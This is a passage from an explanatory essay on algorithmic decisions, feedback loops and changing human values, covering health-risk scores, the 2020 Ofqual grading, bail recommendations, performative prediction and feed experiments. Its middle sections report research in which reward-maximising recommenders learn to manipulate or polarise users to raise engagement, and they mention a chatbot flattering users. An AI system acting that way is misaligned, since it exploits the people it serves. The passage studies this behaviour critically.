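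This was because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention barriers such as transport and work, mistrust, and discrimination as possible causes. Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because the bias was in the target.

To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could reproduce this selection exactly, because the simulation used health data from the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

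In a more practical test, the researchers trained three models that differed only in what they predicted. None used race as an input. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
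|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models did not differ greatly on the usual measures of accuracy, and a developer could have defended any of the targets. But the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

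Doctors had done little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking the same number of patients at random at each score would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative factors also affected enrolment, so the figures don't isolate the doctors' judgment, but having a person at the end of the process did not make up for a badly chosen target.

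This was a proxy gap, and newer data would not have closed it as long as spending remained unequal. The study does not show whether the gap was growing. The researchers discovered it because they could see the algorithm's inputs, target and predictions alongside the patients' medical records, access that outsiders rarely have.

### Grades based on a school's past

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's school exams because of the pandemic. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award grades, including A-level grades, which most universities use to select students. It asked teachers to give the grade each student would probably have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

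Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that teachers' grades would have raised the share of A levels with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Some schools graded more generously than others, so a student's grade would have depended partly on where she studied.

Ofqual therefore used a model that predicted the spread of grades at each school from its past results in the subject, adjusted for how well the new students had done in earlier exams. Suppose a school enters 20 students for history and the model predicts two As and five Bs. The two students the teachers ranked highest get As, and the next five get Bs. The student in third place gets a B even if her teachers are certain she would have earned an A.

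The model gave more weight to teachers' grades if a school had entered fewer than 15 students for a subject, counting past years as well, because statistics are unreliable for small groups. This was statistically reasonable, but students in small classes benefited more from their teachers' optimism as a result.

When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 results, the method placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Accuracy to within one grade is a weak standard for an individual student, who can lose a university place over one grade.

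Before the results came out, critics warned that the method would base students' results on their school's past rather than their own merit, and would penalise improving schools because it left out recent progress, according to emails published by Schools Week (2021). Predictions for an improving school would lag behind its current standard, although this lag came from a change in performance and not in anyone's values.

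Ofqual had also foreseen the problem for very able students at schools with weaker records. Its blog post on the subject, which FE News reprinted, said such a school could appeal if appropriate. But a week before results day, Ofqual explained in *Fairness in awarding* (2020) that students could not challenge their own school's judgment.

A-level students received their results on 13 August. Four days later, after widespread protests, the government abandoned the method. Students then got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

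The target, the grade a student would probably have achieved, was defensible. The main failure was in the record, because a school's past results are weak evidence about one unusual student. The default made this worse by imposing the model's grade without giving the student a simple way to correct it. But the replacement gave up much of the comparability between schools and years that Ofqual had been trying to protect.

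The fault became public within days because students across the country received their grades at the same time and could compare them with what they had expected. Applicants St George's rejected had nothing to compare, and the program did all the initial selection for about four years before anyone reported it.

In each of these four cases, people compared the system's output with some standard at one point in time and found a fault that had been there from the beginning. To measure drift, they would have had to repeat the comparison over time, for example by checking the health algorithm's scores against patients' illnesses every year.

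### How judges respond to recommendations

A recommendation can affect what people do even when they are free to ignore it. Albright used the change in Kentucky's law to measure this effect, because the state calculated risk the same way before and after June 2011. The sample contained about 131,000 cases and excluded offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests.

After the law took effect, lenient bail became about 50% more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. The recommendation accounted for only part of this increase, because the law also required judges to hear the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright attributed a 30–40% increase in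 lenient decisions among defendants near the threshold to the recommendation alone.

The effect also appeared in cases where the risk level gave judges almost no new information. For defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and check it too little. Albright suggests another explanation, that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. In Albright's model, a judge compares the harm she expects each decision to do to her. If she requires money bail, the defendant may stay in jail, which is somewhat bad for her. If she is lenient and he commits misconduct, people will blame her for a visible mistake, but nobody blames her for misconduct after a strict decision.

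Suppose a judge expects a 20% chance of misconduct if she is lenient and a 50% chance that the defendant will stay in jail if she requires money bail. She bears a loss of 4 for a visible mistake and 1 for jailing him. The expected loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for leniency and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for money bail, so she requires money. If she can point to an official recommendation, her loss from a mistake may be only 2. The expected loss from leniency then falls to 0.4, and she chooses it, even though her estimate of the defendant's risk has not changed.

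The two explanations call for different remedies. Training judges to question the score might reduce automation bias, but it would not help judges who already understand the score and follow the recommendation to protect themselves.

Albright's results fit the idea that recommendations protect judges from blame, but do not prove it. The recommendation was part of a state law, so judges may also have followed it out of respect for the legislature. If so, a recommendation from a software company might have less influence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges facing re-election, gives some support to the blame explanation. Just before an election, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

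Even a wrong recommendation can influence a decision. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on a simple calculation. Arithmetic mistakes made some recommendations too high or too low, and these mistakes affected the sentences judges imposed.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied risk scores that Virginia judges could use when sentencing people for serious crimes. An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, reports that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. But judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

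The researchers suggest that judges had objectives besides reducing risk. A judge might think, for instance, that a 19-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to offend again but also less to blame. If judges overrode the scores for such reasons, their overrides were evidence of a proxy gap, because the target left out something they valued. A designer could learn from a pattern of overrides, but would need to know the judges' reasons, since prejudice can also produce one.

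The 2019 version also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. A recommender's effect can therefore change even if its scores do not. The decline does not establish that the scores had drifted from the judges' values, because judges may have lost interest in them or learned from experience that they added little.

In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac concluded that reforms in both Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. These findings need not contradict Albright, who measured judges' first bail decisions rather than how long defendants spent in jail. But they suggest that a large change in the decisions a tool targets may not produce an equally large change in the outcome people care about.

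### Comparison with unaided human judgment

Rejecting a flawed algorithm usually means returning to human decisions, which have flaws of their own. The bias at St George's came from its selectors. England's teachers were more generous at some schools than at others. Albright also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges made harsher bail decisions after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

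Some algorithms might do much better than the people they advise. Albright reports that Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could have cut the number of people in jail by 42% with no increase in crime. The estimate did not come from an experiment, and such estimates are difficult because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if judges had released them.

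Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods to deal with this difficulty and applied them to judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other judges apparently improved on the algorithm, so banning overrides would lose some useful judgment.

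This evidence is stronger for bail than it would be for sentencing. In the bail system studied, the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who overrides the algorithm and predicts misconduct less accurately has failed by the law's own standard. A sentence can also reflect how much the defendant is to blame, so a judge in Virginia who gave a young defendant a shorter sentence might have predicted reoffending less accurately than the algorithm and still have had good reason for her decision.

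Another advantage of a written target is that people can inspect and change it. Once Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with the health algorithm, they could replace the target and keep the same inputs and training process. Changing how thousands of doctors judge their patients' needs would be much harder.

The investigation at St George's also revealed a bias that might have stayed hidden in a panel's private discussions. Lowry and Macpherson point out that 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, and worry about what was happening at other schools. The two schools may have had different applicants, and nobody had collected the figures needed to check, so the comparison does not prove that Westminster's selectors were more biased.

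## How recommendations change the people they learn from

Kentucky's recommendations changed what judges decided. If the state had later trained a new model on those decisions, the model would have learned partly from the judges' own views and partly from the old recommendations.

Media platforms run this loop every day. Suppose a video app moves cooking clips to the top of a viewer's feed because she watched a few last month. She watches more of them because she sees them first. Engineers add these views to the training data, and the next model predicts even more interest in cooking.

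We can't tell from her viewing log whether her tastes have changed. She may have the same tastes as before and watch whatever comes up, in which case the recommender has only distorted its own record. Or she may have come to love cooking because of the clips, which would be induced change. *Values Shape Optimizers Shape Values* proposes that researchers treat human values and the systems that optimise for them as one system, in which each keeps changing the other.

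### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions or live with the decisions based on them. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from the same distribution whichever model the engineers choose. Here, each model produces its own data. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data it produces:

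PR(θ) = average of loss(z, θ) over cases z from D(θ)

Engineers can't usually minimise this directly, because they don't know how people would react to a model they haven't released. Instead they retrain. They collect the data that the current model produced and fit the next model to them:

θ(t+1) = the θ′ that minimises the average of loss(z, θ′) over cases z from D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model.

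Retraining doesn't always reach a stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar might happen with a navigation app. If it predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and the road stays clear. The app then learns to predict a clear road, so drivers return and cause a jam.

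Their main theorem gives conditions that rule this out. The loss must be strongly convex, which means it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ and so has a single minimum. It must also be smooth, which means its slope changes at a rate of at most β when the settings or the data change. The sensitivity ε, which measures how far the data move when the settings move by one unit, must be less than γ/β. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to a unique stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each time.

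Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simpler case that fits a video app. The average time people spend on a video is

watch time = s + kp

where p is the watch time the app predicted, k is the strength of the feedback, and s is the part that doesn't depend on the prediction. A higher prediction increases watch time because the app displays the video more prominently.

Suppose s is 4 minutes, k is 0.5, and the app starts by predicting 10 minutes. People watch for 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 minutes. The next model predicts 9 minutes, and people watch for 8.5. The prediction eventually settles at s/(1−k) = 8 minutes. That prediction is exactly right, although it causes half of the viewing.

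If k were 1.2, the predictions would grow without limit as the model was repeatedly retrained. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions makes them settle, however strong this kind of feedback is. If k is the same for every video, the settled predictions are proportional to s, so the ranking reflects what people would watch without the app's influence.

But k may differ between videos. Suppose a documentary has s = 4 and k = 0.5, while a clip that plays automatically has s = 2 and k = 0.8. The documentary settles at 4/(1−0.5) = 8 minutes and the clip at 2/(1−0.8) = 10, so the app ranks the clip higher. A high s doesn't always mean that a video is valuable, either. Hardt suggests that s might represent a video's quality, but it could also include what Kleinberg and his co-authors call moreishness.

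In Hardt's model, engineers can separate the app's influence (k) from viewers' own interest (s) by comparing three successive predictions. In the first example these were 10, 9 and 8.5. The second change, −0.5, is half the first, −1, so k is 0.5 and s is 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4. The method fails if viewers' interest changes between predictions. If s drops to 3 after the first retraining, the third prediction is 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5. The same calculation then gives k = 1.5, and the engineers would mistake the change in viewers' interest for very strong influence by the app.

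Researchers have extended these results to many other settings. A 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, describes settings in which several systems retrain at once or people lose trust in a system that predicts badly. Retraining also settles in these cases if people's reactions meet suitable conditions.

However, a stable model does not necessarily serve people well. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the difference between a stable model and the most accurate one. The coin could represent a viewer's choice between comedy and sport. Suppose she would choose comedy 70% of the time if the app predicted a 50% chance, and each percentage point the app predicted above 50% would raise that rate by 0.2 points. A prediction of 75% is stable because she would then choose comedy 75% of the time.

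The prediction with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though she then chooses comedy only 77% of the time. It overstates her interest, but it also pushes her further towards comedy, which makes her choices easier to predict, so the error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. Neither figure measures whether she is glad to be watching more comedy.

### Changing the person to earn more reward

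The gain from influencing the viewer is small here, but it can be larger for a system that plans ahead. Platforms increasingly train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which sequence earns the most reward over time. The reward is usually engagement.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models what can happen when a system can change the person it serves. The standard model of reinforcement learning has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each action. The paper adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's cognitive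 state.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts in his natural state, in which he scores each step 10 without conspiracy theories and −100 with them. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each step 100 with them and −100 without them. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the system maximises the total reward and scores each step by Bob's reward function at that moment. Showing him conspiracy theories gives a reward of −100 on the first step, while he still has his original values, and +100 on every later step.

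| Number of steps | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore does best by changing Bob. It can learn to manipulate him without being programmed to, because his reactions are part of the environment in which it learns and changing them is one way to raise the total.

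Scoring every step by the same version of Bob still leaves open which version to use, and the two disagree. Over ten steps, the original Bob would give constant conspiracy theories a score of −1,000 and being left alone a score of 100, while the changed Bob would give them 1,000 and −1,000 respectively. Most people would side with the original Bob, but the numbers don't justify that choice. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same scores, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise. Diana dislikes the nudge until it has energised her, and then she approves of it. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of nudging Diana.

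Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people with two possible reward functions, where the system can change the first into the second but not back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by causing the change.

Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it can cause other harm. Clickbait earns a click now but makes the viewer trust the app less later. A system that plans only one step ahead therefore keeps recommending clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

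The example also depends on its numbers. If Bob gave conspiracy theories a score of 5 after being changed, the system would do better by not changing him. So the model shows that a recommender can have an incentive to change people, but not how often real recommenders have one.

### Holding a person to old values

Learning Bob's reward function once and continuing to use it removes this incentive, because changing his values no longer affects the score. Carroll and colleagues show that this can cause the opposite problem, which they call "reward lock-in".

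Suppose the system learned Bob's reward function when he was a conspiracy theorist. It assigns each conspiracy video a reward of 100, whatever he thinks now. If he loses interest and returns to his natural state, the system will keep showing him the videos and make him a conspiracy theorist again. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a client endorsed at his first session might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question.

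Retraining may not help, because if the engineers ask Bob for his preferences again next year, he may repeat the ones the system has maintained. If they then compared the system with his present opinion, they would find nothing wrong, as with the recruiter who came to value fluency.

A person's values can change even when the system's target is fixed. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, though it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and he comes to hate it. The assistant keeps him writing because it still evaluates his life by an ambition he no longer has.

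A system could follow the original Derek, the present one or some combination, and choosing between these means deciding whose values count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies a milder form of lock-in, in which a personal assistant slows changes in its user's values without stopping them. The paper models a population of users who also influence one another, but a single user is enough to show the main effect.

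The assistant updates its estimate M of the user's values V by the same rule as the translator's app, with λ again setting how quickly old readings fade. The user, meanwhile, adapts to her circumstances, which favour some set of values E. Leaving out other people and random changes, her values move each month by

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here w is how quickly she learns from experience, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its model of her. Because that model is always somewhat out of date, the assistant pulls her towards how she used to be.

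Suppose the weight on free time that would best suit the translator's life rises by 0.02 a month, and each month she closes a fifth of the gap between her current weight and that one, so w is 0.2. Without an assistant, her weight would trail the best one by 0.02/0.2 = 0.1.

Now give her an assistant with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.3. Once everything is moving at the same speed, its estimate trails her values by 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, and it pulls her back by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 a month. To keep moving forward by 0.02, she has to learn 0.08 a month from experience. Since she closes only a fifth of the gap each month, the gap must be 0.4, four times as large as before. In general, when E moves by v each month,

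steady gap = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

A faster assistant with λ = 0.5 would reduce the gap to 0.16. Like the translator's original app, this assistant lags behind her values, but it also delays how her values respond to changes in her life.

A user might not notice that she and her assistant have both fallen behind. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, how often people use the assistant depends on how closely it matches their current values. She and the assistant still agree, so she keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

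The model assumes that some set of values fits present conditions best, and that people do better the closer their values are to it. The paper makes no moral claim about that set and acknowledges that resisting a change in society can be a moral necessity. In the model, an assistant that slowed the adoption of a cruel new norm would count as a failure. The size of α is also an assumption. The paper cites a study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can change beliefs, and in a direction most people would welcome, but it doesn't measure the gradual influence of an assistant that someone uses every day.

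### What simulated users show

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated platform to study how a recommender might change users' preferences over time. The simulated users start with similar tastes and choose an item from a list at each step. Their tastes then shift towards whatever they expect to find more rewarding, given the lists they have seen. Users with certain tastes choose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

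The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the current step and another to maximise it over the long run. They scored users' choices against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their starting tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They trained a third recommender to maximise all three scores over the long run, weighted equally.

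| Recommender | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by driving most users towards the same narrow range of tastes. Their eventual choices had almost no value by the standard of their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less.

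*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes a similar result for political content. The paper uses the term "user tampering" for when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy that increases long-term engagement. In its simulation, a simple learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because it could then satisfy them more reliably with content that suited their new opinions.

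These studies show that standard training methods can produce such strategies without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens on real platforms, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they designed their environment so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences, and that not all real settings will have this property. They expect real people's preferences to change in more complex ways, partly through beliefs about the world. Their simulated users also had no friends, jobs or other sources of news that might counteract the shifts.

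### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments with real people avoid this problem. Some of the largest took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In one of these, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram.

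Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment from the same project. The experiment reduced how much some of more than 23,000 users saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third, again for three months. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably.

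Video recommendations have also had little measurable effect in the short term. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like website with real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people in total, they gave some participants politically balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. The slant had limited effects on participants' policy views, though participants used the site only briefly.

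Two experiments on X did find effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users' opinions more conservative on several questions, including policy priorities and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. The reverse switch had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

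The difference between the two switches may be due to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed led users to follow more conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. An experiment that only turns a ranking off can therefore miss an influence that has already taken effect. In Meta's experiments, too, people switched to chronological feeds after using ranked ones, often for years.

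*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, and moved them up in some people's feeds and down in others'. This shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, making them warmer if they saw fewer of these posts and colder if they saw more.

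These findings conflict less than they appear to. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. On Facebook it reduced uncivil posts but increased political ones, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to affect feelings about political opponents. Results also depend on the outcome measured, since the ranked feed on X affected opinions about particular issues but not feelings about the other party. The platforms also had different algorithms and users, and Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so its ranked feed may have been milder than normal.

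None of these experiments lasted more than three months, so they can't rule out slow changes. Suppose a feed shifted some attitude by 0.005 standard deviations a month. After three months the shift would be 0.015, which even a study of 23,000 people would probably miss. If the shift continued at the same rate, it would reach 0.6 after ten years, which is a large change. It might instead fade, or people might leave the platform, and a short experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

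Another difficulty is that nearly everyone else's feed stays the same during an experiment. If a ranking changes what journalists write or what friends talk about, it affects people in both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them won't reveal that effect.

The experiments also measured political attitudes rather than values. A person can grow colder towards a party, or come to think that crime deserves more attention, without changing her mind about how much honesty or family matters. The studies on X are evidence that a feed can alter opinions within weeks, but neither they nor the studies that found no effect provide much evidence about how years of recommendations affect people's values.

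### Do language models entrench their users' views?

Chatbots could create a similar loop on a larger scale, because millions of people consult the same few models. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes this loop from "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on machine-written text lose information about the original human data. In the chatbot loop, people may have written all the text that models learn from, but a model had already influenced those people. According to the paper, the long-run effects are unknown.

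*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loop will eventually lead people to hold false beliefs with great confidence. In the paper's mathematical model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown quantity, and each person keeps receiving new, noisy evidence about it. A language model learns from what its users believe, combines their views and reports the result back to them.

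The trouble comes from double counting. A user tells the model what she thinks, and the model's answer partly reflects her own opinion. She treats the answer as independent evidence, becomes more confident, and passes that confidence back to the model. If N−1 people use one model, the model gives each user's view a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's view a weight of λ₂, the outcome depends on

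(N−1)λ₁λ₂

If this value is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, confidence in old beliefs grows faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group settles on a false answer. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to cause this. In all 15 simulations with the value at 1.1, the group settled on a false answer.

In Hardt's model, too, the outcome without a penalty depends on whether each round of feedback multiplies the effect of earlier rounds by more or less than 1. Real people may keep that multiplier below 1 by checking facts elsewhere. As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people's trust in a model may also grow more slowly than the number of people it represents. For example, someone who reads a poll of five million people doesn't trust it a million times as much as a conversation with five friends.

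Qiu and colleagues then had a small language model play 100 people who held views on four disputed topics, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, these simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read and summarised all their opinions. On every topic, the views converged near one end of the range. This shows how a feedback loop might work in ordinary language, but the convergence may partly reflect how the model tends to respond to an authority it has been told to trust, and real people can be harder to sway.

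The real-world test used WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models on a third-party website. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, especially among the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. If models entrench views by learning from their users, this variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

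The results were mixed. Over the year, the variety of value-related concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three version changes the researchers could examine. When they studied the most active 1% of users and controlled for each user's identity and other differences, all six measures of variety fell after version changes. Only two of these falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

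Even a clear fall would have been hard to interpret. A person might ask a chatbot about fewer moral topics because the new version is better at spreadsheets, not because her views have narrowed. A new version's behavior can also change what people write, whether or not it learned anything from its users. If it flatters people, as GPT-4o did for a few days in 2025, it could strengthen their existing opinions.

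Other research gives firmer evidence for one half of the loop, that models influence people's views. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on a policy issue. To confirm the whole loop, researchers would also have to show that models learn the shifted views and pass them on. Qiu and colleagues suggest that chatbot companies could run randomised trials on their own users, or that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies, but they had run neither kind of trial themselves.

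## Whose values should count when values change

People's values change whether or not a recommender causes the change, so a system that serves someone for years may have to choose between her earlier and later values. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard this instruction and help her order fast food.

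If Alice is merely hungry and still thinks the rule is wise, her present values support a refusal even though her present request doesn't. But if she has thought about it for weeks and decided that she would rather enjoy her meals and accept the risk, an assistant that keeps refusing goes against her present values. It is also doing what she once asked, so it isn't obviously making an error.

### The case for present values

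The choice concerns Alice's own life, and only the present Alice can consider new information and change her mind. Her later judgment also draws on more experience, because she now knows what months without fast food are like, which she could only guess at when she gave the instruction.

These reasons have limits. A later judgment may be worse if the person is drunk, exhausted or misled. A person's authority over their own life also doesn't extend to other people's lives. Suppose the hiring firm's managers come to prefer applicants who share their religion. A tool that still applies their earlier, fairer standard has drifted from their present values, and the applicants are better off. Drift is a reason for a designer to look for a mistake, which may be in the new values rather than in the tool.

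### Past commitments and past desires

In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this a standard example of binding oneself in advance. Ulysses' case is easy because the song impairs his judgment for only a short time, he foresees this, and he will be glad afterwards that the crew ignored him.

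Derek Parfit describes a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, his mind is not clouded, and he may have thought carefully about the question. But his wife made her promise to the young man, and she may feel that the older one cannot release her from it.

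Most past desires have a weaker claim than this. Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A man who wants to swim this evening has no reason to do so if he no longer wants to by then. Other desires are unconditional, as when a young man wants to be a poet whether or not he still wants it later. Even so, it is hard to believe that he has a reason to write poems at sixty if he lost all interest in poetry long ago.

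Alice's instruction was closer to the nobleman's document, because she expected to change her mind and asked the assistant to resist. A recommender's record rarely contains requests like that. Someone who gave five stars to a thriller in 2001 was not asking to be shown thrillers after she tired of them. A system can use old ratings and clicks as evidence of what a user values now, but it does not have to honour them as commitments.

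### Choosing for a future self

A recommender could instead aim at what the person will later endorse. This is often sensible. People save for a pension because they will need the money when they are older, and they are usually grateful later that they did. But a choice can also determine the values by which the person later judges it.

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) describes a woman deciding whether to marry. She knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and if she stays single she will prefer being married. Bykvist argues that how she would feel about the life she didn't choose is irrelevant, and that she should consider how she would feel about marriage if she were married and about single life if she were single.

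This excludes selves who will never exist, but not past selves. The young man who wanted to be a poet did exist, whichever life the older man goes on to lead, so discounting the young man's ambition requires a further argument.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul doubts that people can always foresee how they would feel. A woman who has never had a child cannot know what having one would be like, and the experience may also change what she cares about. Paul suggests that she can decide based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

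A recommender can't solve this problem just by reporting that 90% of similar women were glad they had children. Paul worries that a woman who simply followed the figure would leave her own point of view out of one of the most personal decisions of her life. The figure also comes from women whom parenthood has already changed. They may be right about their own lives, but their approval alone cannot settle whether someone who doesn't yet share their values should want to acquire them.

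People sometimes work towards a value that they only partly grasp, as Agnes Callard discusses in *Aspiration* (2018). Suppose a student takes a course in classical music because she suspects that she is missing something, although symphonies still bore her. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, explains that on Callard's view the student can see one side of her reason now, but only her later self will fully see the other. A music app that counts skipped slow movements as evidence of dislike would stop offering her symphonies. A better app would keep them available, but on Callard's account only the student herself can do the work of coming to love the music.

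### Weighing the selves together

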